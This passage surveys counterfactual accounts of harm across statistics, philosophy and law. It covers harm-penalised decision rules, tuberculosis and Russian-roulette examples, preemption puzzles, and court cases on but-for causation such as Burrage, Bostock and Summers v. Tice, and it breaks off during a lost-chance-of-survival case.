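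Additivity is sufficient because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each average involves only one potential outcome. Harm is not additive. If 1 stands for survival and 0 for death, a treatment harms a patient when y₀(1 − y₁) = 1, and the average of this product depends on how the two outcomes are correlated across patients. In the trial with 50% survival in both arms, that average could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

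When the only options are a drug and no treatment, a loss that distinguishes harm from benefit is additive only if it weights them equally. Giving harm more weight makes the loss non-additive, so the expected loss cannot be estimated.

Koch and Imai also prove that, with two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some standard loss. Switching from no treatment to treatment changes an additive loss by a term that depends on y₁ minus a term that depends on y₀. A standard loss can assign the first term to patients who receive treatment and the second to those who do not, so switching changes both losses by the same amount. With two options, a trial can therefore estimate a counterfactual loss only if some standard loss would have led to the same choices.

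With three or more options, some additive losses have no standard equivalent. Take the judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and suppose that detention prevents all crime. A crime costs 40. Supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released costs 1, and detaining such a person costs 10. The figures are invented, and the last three rows give the expected loss per person:

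| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No crime if released | 80% | 20% |
| No crime if supervised | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from release | 8 | 32 |
| Loss from supervision | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Loss from detention | 8 | 2 |

The judge should supervise group A and detain group B. No standard loss that applies the same costs to both groups could produce this recommendation. The two groups have the same crime rate as each other under supervision, and also under detention, so a standard loss must rank these two options the same way for both groups. The judge can still calculate the counterfactual loss using only the crime rate under each decision, which a trial could supply.

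Koch and Imai consider a second penalty, for releasing someone who commits a crime but would not have done so under supervision. This penalty depends on both potential outcomes of the same person, so a trial cannot estimate it without further assumptions. If supervision never caused anyone to commit a crime, the share of such people would equal the crime rate under release minus the crime rate under supervision, which is 10% in group A and 70% in group B.

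More generally, when outcomes are either good or bad, every loss is additive if the options can be ordered so that each is at least as good for everyone as the one before. This condition is more useful to the judge than to the doctor, because a doctor choosing between a drug and no treatment would have to assume that the drug harms nobody, which is uncertain.

### Russian roulette and the harm rate

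Critics also object that penalising harm can lead to absurd choices even when the harm rate is known. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's game of Russian roulette, switching guns cuts the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, but switching scores −1/21 if a death it causes counts twice as much as a life it saves.

This score depends on the harm rate as well as on the two risks. Switching kills a share h of players and saves h + 1/42, so it scores

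0.5(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2.

The player should switch only if h is below 1/42. If the two guns are independent, h is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the score is −1/21. If everyone who would die with the second gun would also have died with the first, h is 0 and the score is +1/84. Independence seems right for two separate guns. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which extends Pearl's models to outcomes that are partly random, also treats the two outcomes as independent.

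Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to average before comparing, which gives the switch a score of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, the same score it would get if it harmed nobody.

Koch and colleagues object that "average first" could mean more than one rule. When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, counting half of any gain and all of any loss is equivalent to the formula 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). But when the survival probabilities 5/6 and 6/7 replace y₀ and y₁, the verbal rule gives +1/84 and the formula gives −1/21. They also prove that, with two options and under mild conditions, averaging first always leads to the same choice as some score with no counterfactual part. Averaging first thus avoids the absurd choice by removing the special weight on harm.

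Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the answer depends on how one models the outcomes, and think this is useful because it forces people to say what they count as harm. They imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could make a change and instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Nothing here is random, but the company has no reason to care which customers it keeps. It should therefore average over customers before comparing the two options, and make the change because it would lose fewer of them.

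### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which appears only with three or more options. In their invented example, a patient with latent tuberculosis (infection without active disease) can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. There are six possible outcomes, numbered from 1 for the worst to 6 for the best:

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
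|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1): 1/6 | Latent infection (4): 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant infection (2): 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5): 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant infection (3): 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6): 1/6 |

Suppose a clinic counts a patient as harmed if a new treatment leaves them even slightly worse off than the current one would. The clinic switches to the new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms.

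Strong antibiotics harm patients who develop a resistant infection but would have had a latent one without treatment. Half of all patients develop a resistant infection on strong antibiotics, and at most 1/6 would have died without treatment. Strong antibiotics therefore harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and benefit the rest, so the clinic adopts them. By the same reasoning, weak antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients compared with strong ones, so the clinic switches to those. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would, so the clinic goes back to no treatment.

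The cycle arises under any joint distribution of each patient's potential outcomes, so better data would not remove it. Sawant and Stensrud argue that it arises because the rule ignores the size of each gain and loss, so that avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea.

Ranking treatments by expected utility avoids this problem, but somebody has to assign a value to each outcome. With values of 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. With values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first at 6.0, followed by weak antibiotics at 5.0 and no treatment at 4.2. Values of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable choice of values can produce any ranking of the three.

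### The axiomatic reply

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual scoring with the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under uncertainty. The axioms require that an agent can compare any two prospects and that its preferences are not circular. If it prefers one prospect to another, it must still do so after mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Sufficiently small changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference. An agent meets these conditions if and only if it maximises the average of some utility function.

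The prospects are usually lotteries over outcomes that actually happen. Koch and colleagues instead use lotteries over the decision and all the potential outcomes. This distinguishes surviving when one would have died untreated from surviving when one would have survived anyway, and an agent can consistently value one more than the other. They prove that maximising an expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms on this larger set of prospects.

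On this view, the clinic's preferences are not circular, because strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment are a different prospect from strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak ones.

This means the clinic doesn't contradict itself, but it would still pay for three changes of treatment and end up with the one it started with. Koch and colleagues accept that pairwise choices between treatments can cycle in this way. They consider it more natural for someone who wants the best of the three to score them all together with one utility function, which rules out cycles.

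The ranking of two options can then depend on a third. In one of their examples, an agent prefers option A to option B if a third option would succeed a quarter of the time, but B to A if the third option would succeed three-quarters of the time. This can happen even if the agent cannot choose the third option.

### One default or several

The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also avoids cycles if the default stays fixed. Each action then has one score, its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, even if the estimates of harm are wrong.

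The tuberculosis example shows what happens when the default changes. Suppose the outcomes have values from 1 to 6 and a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent. The harm formula, which counts the size of each loss, gives these expected harms:

| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
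| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

Every option has an expected utility of 3.5, so for any λ above zero, less harm means a higher score. Each row gives a consistent ranking, and a cycle appears only if we combine comparisons from different rows. Giving no treatment beats giving strong antibiotics in the first row, strong antibiotics beat weak ones in the second, and weak antibiotics beat giving no treatment in the third.

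A clinic using this score would not cycle between treatments, even with a changing default. If the clinic always uses its current treatment as the default, it switches only when the new treatment's expected utility is higher by more than λ times the expected harm. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so no series of switches can lead back to the first treatment. Sawant and Stensrud's clinic does cycle, because it counts patients and ignores the size of their losses. Their example is a good argument against minimising harm rates relative to a changing standard of care, but it does not apply to the harm formula with a fixed default.

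A fixed default also has a drawback, because the ranking depends on which treatment is the default. In the table, whichever treatment is the default ranks first. Two hospitals with the same patients, data and values could therefore each rank its own standard treatment highest without being inconsistent.

### Where the causal model comes from

An agent cannot use an objective, even a consistent one, if it cannot calculate its score. Richens and colleagues' objective requires a causal model, and the right model cannot be determined from survival rates.

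Knowing how a treatment works can supply some of the missing information. Doctors could record which patients treatment 2 killed through an allergic reaction, but not how many of them would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues' figure of half depends on an assumption about who has the allergy.

If each patient's outcome with treatment were independent of their outcome without it, both treatments would harm the same share of patients, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Treatment 1 harms nobody only because, when it fails, the disease takes the same course as it would have without treatment.

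For some conditions, the same person can try both options. Dawid and Senn describe a study in which volunteers took two formulations of a drug in a repeated crossover, so that researchers could check whether the difference between the formulations varied from person to person. The researchers found no evidence that it did, and the average over all volunteers was a better guide for each volunteer than that volunteer's own results. This method assumes that people respond the same way each time, and it cannot work when the outcome is death.

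### The interventionist alternative

Dawid, Senn, Sarvet and Stensrud would define harm without a model of counterfactual outcomes. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define interventionist harm as giving a patient a treatment with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given the patient's known relevant features. Experiments can measure everything in this definition. Under it, if two treatments both have 80% survival, neither is harmful compared with the other, even if one of them kills people who would otherwise have lived.

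They argue that medicine already works this way. Once trials show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one, a doctor who uses either has met the standard of care. Some patients may die on one treatment when the other would have saved them. If the doctor has still respected "first, do no harm", the harm in that principle cannot be counterfactual harm.

Dawid and Senn go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Giving each patient the treatment with the best chance of recovery produces the most recoveries, so a rule that leads to different treatments must produce fewer. In the roulette game, refusing to switch causes one extra death for every 42 players.

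The arithmetic is correct, but it settles the ethical question only for people who care solely about the number of recoveries. Koch and colleagues answer that decision-makers should choose their own values and statisticians should work out what follows from them. The argument also does not help choose between two treatments with equal recovery rates, the case that Richens and colleagues use to motivate their measure.

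Researchers also disagree about whether there are facts for a counterfactual analysis to estimate. Such an analysis sorts patients into those whom a treatment would save, those it would kill, and those who would live or die either way. Sarvet and Stensrud recall Dawid's comparison of these groups to an "imaginary can-opener", since there may be no real feature that determines which group a patient belongs to.

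In Gelman and Mikhaeil's snakebite example, two genetic conditions determine which antidote fails, so doctors could test for them. If everyone must have the same antidote, the better one saves 36 patients in 42. If doctors can test each patient, only the one in 42 with both conditions dies. Testing therefore saves five more lives in 42 than giving everyone the better antidote, while switching everyone from the worse antidote to the better one saves only one more. Interventionists would use the test, since a patient's genes can be measured. The two camps therefore disagree only about differences between patients that nobody has measured.

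Koch and Imai point out that additive losses fit the framework for causal inference that Dawid proposed in 2000, because they require only the distribution of outcomes under each decision separately. An interventionist judge could therefore accept a penalty for detaining people who would have committed no crime if released, even though the penalty depends on what would have happened.

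## Cases in which the comparison misjudges who did harm

Even when everyone knows what would have happened otherwise, comparing it with what did happen can give the wrong answer about who did harm. Critics of the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, rely mainly on three kinds of case:

- Preemption: one cause brings about an outcome that a waiting backup cause would otherwise have produced. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later.
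- Overdetermination: several causes occur together, each sufficient for the outcome. Two gunmen, X and Y, independently shoot Z at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him.
- Omission: someone fails to act. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but decides to keep them, and Robin would have been happier with them.

Let having the clubs, or being alive, be worth 1, and the alternative 0. The account then works as follows:

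| Action | What happened | Without the action | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals the clubs | Bob has no clubs: 0 | Eve steals them: 0 | 0 |
| X shoots Z | Z dies: 0 | Y's bullet kills Z: 0 | 0 |
| Batman keeps the clubs | Robin has no clubs: 0 | Robin has clubs: 1 | 1 |

The comparison therefore implies that Alice did not harm Bob. It also implies that neither X nor Y harmed Z, so nobody harmed Z even though he died. But it implies that Batman did harm Robin. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

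### Did Batman harm Robin?

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the verdict that Batman harms Robin. In Bradley's version of the story, the Joker talks Batman into keeping the clubs. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. But the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, so if the change of mind does Robin no harm, neither does the Joker. Hanna concludes that Batman and the Joker both harm Robin, though only slightly.

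A reader who doubts that the Joker harms Robin can reject this argument. Hanna suggests that such a reader could keep the comparative account but require a minimum loss for harm. But if Batman had planned to give Robin a fortune, changing his mind would still count as harming Robin.

Richens and colleagues avoid the verdict by choosing a different default action. If Batman keeps the clubs by default, keeping them does no harm. If he were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would do a harm of 1. This gives sensible answers, but the choice of default depends on what people owe each other, which the formula does not specify.

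### Several events that do harm together

Z would have lived if neither gunman had fired. The philosopher Neil Feit therefore proposes that the two shots harm Z together, although neither harms Z alone. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) examines several versions of this idea. In the simplest, a group of events harms a person if that person would have been better off had none of the events happened, and no smaller group within it passes the same test. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby.

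Feit also counts any combination of groups that pass this test. Suppose three people shoot, and any two of the bullets are enough to kill. Each pair of shots passes the test, so Feit can say that all three shots together harm the victim.

Carlson and colleagues show that Feit's rule leads to a contradiction. A man with a headache takes two painkillers. One would have cured him, but two also give him heartburn. Suppose his welfare is 0 with no pill, 10 with one and 7 with both. If he had skipped just one pill, he would have been at 10, so taking pill A harms him, and so does taking pill B. By Feit's rule, taking both pills also harms him overall. But with neither pill he would have been at 0, so if benefit is the mirror image of harm, taking both also benefits him overall, which contradicts the first verdict.

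Dropping the combining rule removes the contradiction but creates a problem in another case. Suppose X and Y each inject Z with a substance that is harmless on its own, and the mixture kills him. Z would have lived if either injection had been missing, so each injection counts individually as harming him. The pair then fails the condition about smaller groups, so under the simple version the injections do not harm Z together. Carlson and colleagues consider this a clearer case of joint harm than the case of the two gunmen.

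The idea also does little to explain what Alice did wrong. Eve never stole anything, so the harmful group would have to consist of Alice's theft and something like Eve's decision to rob Bob. Alice's theft would still be harmless by itself. Belonging to a harmful group also means little. Suppose X shoots and kills Z, and Y then shoots the dead body, but Y would have killed Z if X had not. The two shots form a harmful group, although Y's shot did nothing to Z.

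### Comparing with doing nothing

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman changes the baseline, so that you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. Immerman's main example is a man called Knight, who chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has been learning techniques to control his anger, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. The usual comparison implies that the choking did Phil no harm. On Immerman's account it did harm him, because he would have been better off if Knight had left him alone.

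The account also implies that Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs, since Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. It has the less welcome implication that a man who adopts a dog and neglects it does not harm the dog. Immerman replies that the man fails to benefit the dog, and that some failures to benefit are worse than some harms.

*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) argues that comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing can misjudge harm when the agent does two things at once. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian hard, which is worth −10 to Brian, while singing him a nice song worth +4. Brian ends up at −6, and would have been at 0 if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick were softer, at −4, and the song nicer, at +10, Brian would end up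 at +6, and the kick would not count as harm. The usual comparison gets both cases right because it removes only the act being judged.

The comparison could be revised to ask what would have happened if the agent had done only the action being judged. Johansson and Risberg reply with a case of two chemicals that cause great pleasure when injected together but great pain when injected separately. Someone who receives both feels only pleasure, but the revised comparison implies that each injection harmed her.

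Immerman's account also has difficulty when the backup is another person. If Eve would have taken Bob's clubs had Alice done nothing, the account still implies that Alice did Bob no harm. Immerman welcomes this kind of reasoning in the case of a rescuer who dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of a drunk driver's path. Johansson and Risberg had earlier criticised the account with a case in which Knight's brother would have choked Phil if Knight had not, but they now think a defender could reasonably deny that Knight harmed Phil. Denying harm is harder to accept for a thief like Alice, who was not trying to protect Bob from anything.

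### Choosing which options to compare

Thieme argues in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* that the usual comparison describes the action too narrowly. In one example, Jill punches Jack, a film star, and ruins his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. Compared with what she would otherwise have done, the punch counts as a benefit. If we instead compare attacking Jack with not attacking him, the attack is a harm, and so is the punch, because it is a way of attacking him.

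Thieme's rule for choosing the comparison divides the outcomes the agent could bring about into those more like the best outcome for the person and those more like the worst. Suppose Jack's life would be worth 100 if Jill left him alone, 30 if she punched him and 0 if she shot him. If we judge likeness by these numbers alone, the punch belongs with the shooting, which gives the comparison Thieme wants.

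The rule gives a strange result if the punch is mild. Suppose it leaves Jack at 95. The rule then groups the punch with leaving him alone, so the relevant comparison is between shooting Jack and not shooting him. Punching him is a way of not shooting him, so the definition implies that the punch benefits him.

Thieme accepts that the dividing line is somewhat vague, and limits the definition to acts by a single agent. The definition doesn't resolve the case of Alice. It treats all of an agent's options as neutral when they leave a person equally well off, and Bob loses his clubs whether Alice steals them or not.

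### Causing someone to be worse off

Causal accounts define harming someone as causing them to be in a bad state, but they differ over what makes a state bad. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists three answers: the state is bad in itself, it is worse than the person's earlier state, or the person would have been better off not being in it.

*What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a historical baseline, which compares people with how they were before the event. This seems to handle the golf clubs case well, because Bob had clubs before Alice arrived and then lost them, while Robin never had any. But if someone sabotages a cure for a chronic illness, the patient is no worse off than before, although the sabotage seems clearly harmful.

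Causal accounts also have to explain what it is to cause something. Richens and colleagues point out that formal methods for identifying causes themselves use counterfactuals. Northcott's account in *Harm and Causation* includes the comparison, so that one action rather than another causes someone to be worse off. Immerman objects that, on any contrastive account, almost any action is harmful compared with something, as giving a needy person $100 is compared with giving them $200. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* suggests that neither the comparative nor the causal account is true, since both face seemingly fatal counterexamples.

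### Ordinary cases

All the examples so far specify what would have happened otherwise. Adam Wingårdh argued in 2026 that in most ordinary cases of harm, there is no fact about this. He thinks it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been. If he is right, counterfactual accounts fail in most ordinary cases of harm, not just in unusual ones with backup thieves.

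In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a related problem about chance. Suppose someone punches a stranger in the street. Without the punch, the stranger would probably have walked home unhurt, but might have stepped in front of a bus. Peet and Pitcovski argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals leaves the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the comparative account can avoid this only with a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical possibilities.

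The harm formula from Richens and colleagues partly avoids the problem because it averages over what might have happened. Suppose that without the punch there was a 999 in 1,000 chance that the stranger would have been 10 points better off, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would have been 1,000 points worse off. The punch then has an expected harm of 9.99 and an expected benefit of 1. Calculating these values requires the probabilities, but not knowledge of which possibility would have come about. The formula would also assign at least a little harm to almost every action, so it can't be used by itself to tell which actions are harmful overall.

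### Two formal repairs

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility in place of a default action. This is a level of welfare, written d, against which they judge the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worth less to the person than d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

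We test whether an action caused an outcome by replacing the action with the alternative and seeing whether the outcome changes. We may hold other facts fixed during the test, but only as they actually were.

The default utility, d, deals with omissions. If Robin had no reason to expect clubs, d is the value to him of having none, so not giving him the clubs does him no harm. Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in parts of Europe where waiters don't expect one.

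Richens and colleagues keep the default action but let the user choose which causal paths, or chains of influence from the action to the outcome, to count. When we switch to the default action, anything on an excluded path stays as it actually was. We then apply the harm formula as usual.

Both methods can handle Alice's theft. Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve robs him, and B be 1 if he keeps his clubs. Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice does not, so E = 1 − A, and Bob keeps his clubs only if A and E are both 0. Alice does rob Bob, so A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0.

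- The ordinary comparison sets A to 0. E becomes 1, so B is still 0 and the harm is zero.
- Beckers and colleagues' method sets d to 1, since Bob could expect to keep his clubs. The actual outcome, 0, is below this. If we hold E at 0 and set A to 0, B becomes 1. The theft therefore caused the loss, and Alice harmed Bob.
- Richens and colleagues' method takes not robbing Bob as the default and excludes the path through Eve. E stays at 0 when A changes to 0, so B becomes 1 and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

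The case of the two gunmen is harder. Y did fire, so Z still dies if we remove X's shot and hold Y's fixed. X's decision also did not influence Y's, so Richens and colleagues have no path between them to exclude, and the harm done by X's shot remains zero. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two shots together caused the death and each was only part of the cause. This is close to Feit's answer, but it still does not imply that X's shot by itself harmed Z.

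### Counterexamples on both sides

Richens and colleagues criticise the default utility using an example in which someone else repays a theft. Suppose Bob has $100, Alice steals $60, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $60. Bob ends up with $100, as he would have if Alice had left him alone, so Alice did no harm under the ordinary comparison. If we exclude the path from the theft to Eve's gift, holding the gift fixed, Bob would have had $160 without the theft, so Alice did $60 of harm.

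If the default utility is $100, Bob is not harmed under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because he has not fallen below the default. They measure the size of a harm in a companion paper, and that measure gives $60 only if the default is at least $160. Bob had no reason to expect $160, and the required default would rise with the amount Alice stole.

Another counterexample concerns a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries to save him, and another will fire if he does not. The second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But Beckers and colleagues' test lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the test implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

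Richens and colleagues find no harm here, whether they count every path or only the direct one from the officer to the soldier. They admit that the officer's choice would count as harmful if they excluded only the path through the first sharpshooter, but say that this is not the harm people have in mind. Their method lets the user reject an unsuitable path, whereas under Beckers and colleagues' definition an act counts as harmful if any permitted combination of fixed facts gives that result.

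Beckers and colleagues' definition also considers every alternative action. Under it, even treatment 1 from the earlier medical example does harm, because of every 100 patients who receive it, 16 die who would have survived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that we usually judge a medicine's harms against no treatment, not against the best treatment for each patient.

Beckers and colleagues object that a comparison with a default action always assigns that action zero harm, even when it is standard care and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction to it. A default utility avoids this result because it need not be the utility of any particular action. Richens and colleagues answer that the user can choose no treatment as the default instead.

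They also object that Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing paths, so a user can pick whichever ones produce the desired answer. Two of Richens and colleagues' own examples illustrate the problem. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal model, so Alice does a harm of 1 in both if only the direct path counts, and no harm in either if every path counts.

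Richens and colleagues count only the direct path for the theft, but they count every path for the shooting because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture. They treat the choice of paths, like the choice of default, as part of the question. That is reasonable, but it means the causal model and the person's utilities alone do not determine whether an action was harmful.

Beckers and colleagues address such cases with a definition of strict harm, which also requires that the alternative action would not have left the person worse off. They apply it to an automated car that finds a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Suppose Bob's injury from the fence is worth 0.5, hitting the stationary car 0, and escaping injury 1. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him.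 The harm was not strict, because without the swerve his car would actually have hit the stationary one, which would have been worse for him. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if his car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm was strict.

The choice of paths would also affect what such a car does. Suppose it maximises utility minus λ times harm, and the default is to stay on course. If it counts every path, swerving causes no harm and scores 0.5, so the car swerves. If it counts only the direct path, swerving causes 0.5 harm and scores 0.5 − 0.5λ, while staying on course scores 0. With λ above 1, the car would stay on course and drive into the stationary car.

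## But-for causation in law

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the injury would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty did not examine him and told him to see his own doctor. The watchman died a few hours later. The court found that the doctor had been careless, but his widow lost her claim because the poison would have killed him before the hospital could have given an antidote.

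Causation is only one part of a negligence claim. Someone who has suffered an injury must show:

- Duty: the defendant owed them reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant did not take that care.
- Factual cause: the injury would not have happened without the breach.
- Scope of liability, also called legal or proximate cause: the injury is connected closely enough to what made the conduct careless.

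The last requirement matters because the but-for test alone would make people liable for too much. Suppose a driver is speeding, and a tree falls on the car and hurts a passenger. At the legal speed, the car would have been further back when the tree fell, so the speeding is a but-for cause of the injury. But speeding doesn't make trees more likely to fall, so the driver is not liable for the injury.

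The breach also determines the default action, which Richens and colleagues leave to whoever poses the question. If a driver doing 50 in a 30 zone hits a child, the court compares this with the same trip at 30, not with staying at home. If the child would have suffered the same injury at 30, the speeding did not cause it, although the driving did.

### A drug sale and three dismissals

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014) was about causation. Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely" without it.

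The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and the government conceded it had no evidence that Banka would have lived. The Court compared a baseball team that wins 1–0 after its first batter hits a home run with one that wins 5–2 after the same start. People would say the 1–0 win resulted from the home run, but not the 5–2 win.

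The prosecutors wanted a looser test that still excluded trivial contributions, but they could not say how large a contribution had to be. The Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. The but-for test has a clearer threshold, although the outcome still depends on the standard of proof. Testimony that death would have been "very less likely" without the drug might well have satisfied a civil court, which requires only that causation be more likely than not, but a criminal jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

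In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a federal law against dismissing someone "because of" their sex covers dismissing them for being gay or transgender. Three people said their employers had done this. Gerald Bostock, for example, lost his job with a county in Georgia shortly after joining a gay softball league.

Suppose an employer dismisses gay employees and nobody else:

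| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Dismissed | Keeps job |
| Woman | Keeps job | Dismissed |

Krishnamurthi and Salib, in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, describe the majority's test as changing one characteristic at a time. Bostock is a man attracted to men. A woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so his sex was a but-for cause of his dismissal. Justice Alito objected in dissent that sexual orientation is a separate characteristic from sex. If we change Bostock's sex but keep his orientation fixed, the comparison is with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed.

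Both sides could agree on every entry in the table, but they disagreed about what to hold fixed, much as Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues do in cases of preemption. The court ruled by six votes to three that dismissing someone for being gay or transgender counts as sex discrimination.

The majority also said that an event can have many but-for causes. Shu (2022) traces the belief that it can have only one to a 2009 opinion in which the Court wrote "the but-for cause" when it should have written "a but-for cause". Many lower courts then required employees to prove that discrimination was the only cause of their dismissal.

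### Two fires

The but-for test fails under overdetermination. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned Kingston's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed the timber, so the railway could argue that it would have burned even if the railway had been careful. Anyone who had started the other fire could have argued the same. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss.

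The Wisconsin court suggested that the railway would not have been liable if the other fire had started naturally. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, drops that limit. When each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm without the others, the *Restatement* treats them all as factual causes, even if a competing cause is innocent. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted a similar rule for a victim who receives two fatal wounds at once, but neither accepted nor rejected it, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

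The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that actually existed. It works as follows for the railway's fire:

1. Take the railway's fire, the dry timber and the wind that carried the fire there. Together they were sufficient to burn the timber.
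2. Remove the railway's fire. Dry timber and wind are not sufficient, so the fire was necessary to the set.
3. The railway's fire was therefore a cause of the loss.

By the same reasoning, the other fire is also a cause. Neither fire is necessary to a set that contains both, but a condition is a cause if it is necessary to at least one sufficient set. In an example from the *Restatement*, three people carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, though any two would have been enough. Each person is necessary to a set of two, so each is a cause.

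The test also gives the expected answer when Alice steals Bob's clubs before Eve can. Eve's theft never happened, so it cannot be part of any set. The test is harder to apply when a victim drinks poison but dies of a gunshot before the poison acts, because the poisoning looks sufficient for death. Wright answers that a set sufficient for death by poison must include the victim being alive when the poison takes effect, which this victim was not. This is convincing, but we have to know how poison kills before we can apply the test.

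NESS also counts causes that the Supreme Court would reject. In the 5–2 baseball game, the home run and any two of the other runs were sufficient to beat a team that scored twice. Without the home run, the other two runs would only tie the game. The home run is therefore a NESS cause of the win, although the Court thought it would be surprising to read that the win resulted from it.

### Hunters and drug makers

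In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, and shot hit him in the eye. Only one of them fired the pellet that damaged the eye, so the but-for test has a clear answer, but nobody could tell which hunter it was. Because the two were equally likely to have fired it, the victim could not show that either was more likely than not to have injured him. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not done it, and held both liable because neither could.

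*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) presented the same problem with far more defendants. Around 200 companies had made DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. Judith Sindell could not find out who had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market, and made each liable for its own share of the damages unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

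Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company sold 30% of the pills. It pays each daughter $300,000, or $300 million in total. Its pills injured about 300 of the women, so the total is about right even though almost every individual payment is wrong. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York went further and made companies pay their share even if they could prove they had not made a particular woman's pills.

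### A lost chance of survival

Doctors at Group Health in Washington State failed to diagnose Leslie Herskovits's lung cancer for about six months. The delay cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and he died. Since he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, his family could not meet the usual but-for test.

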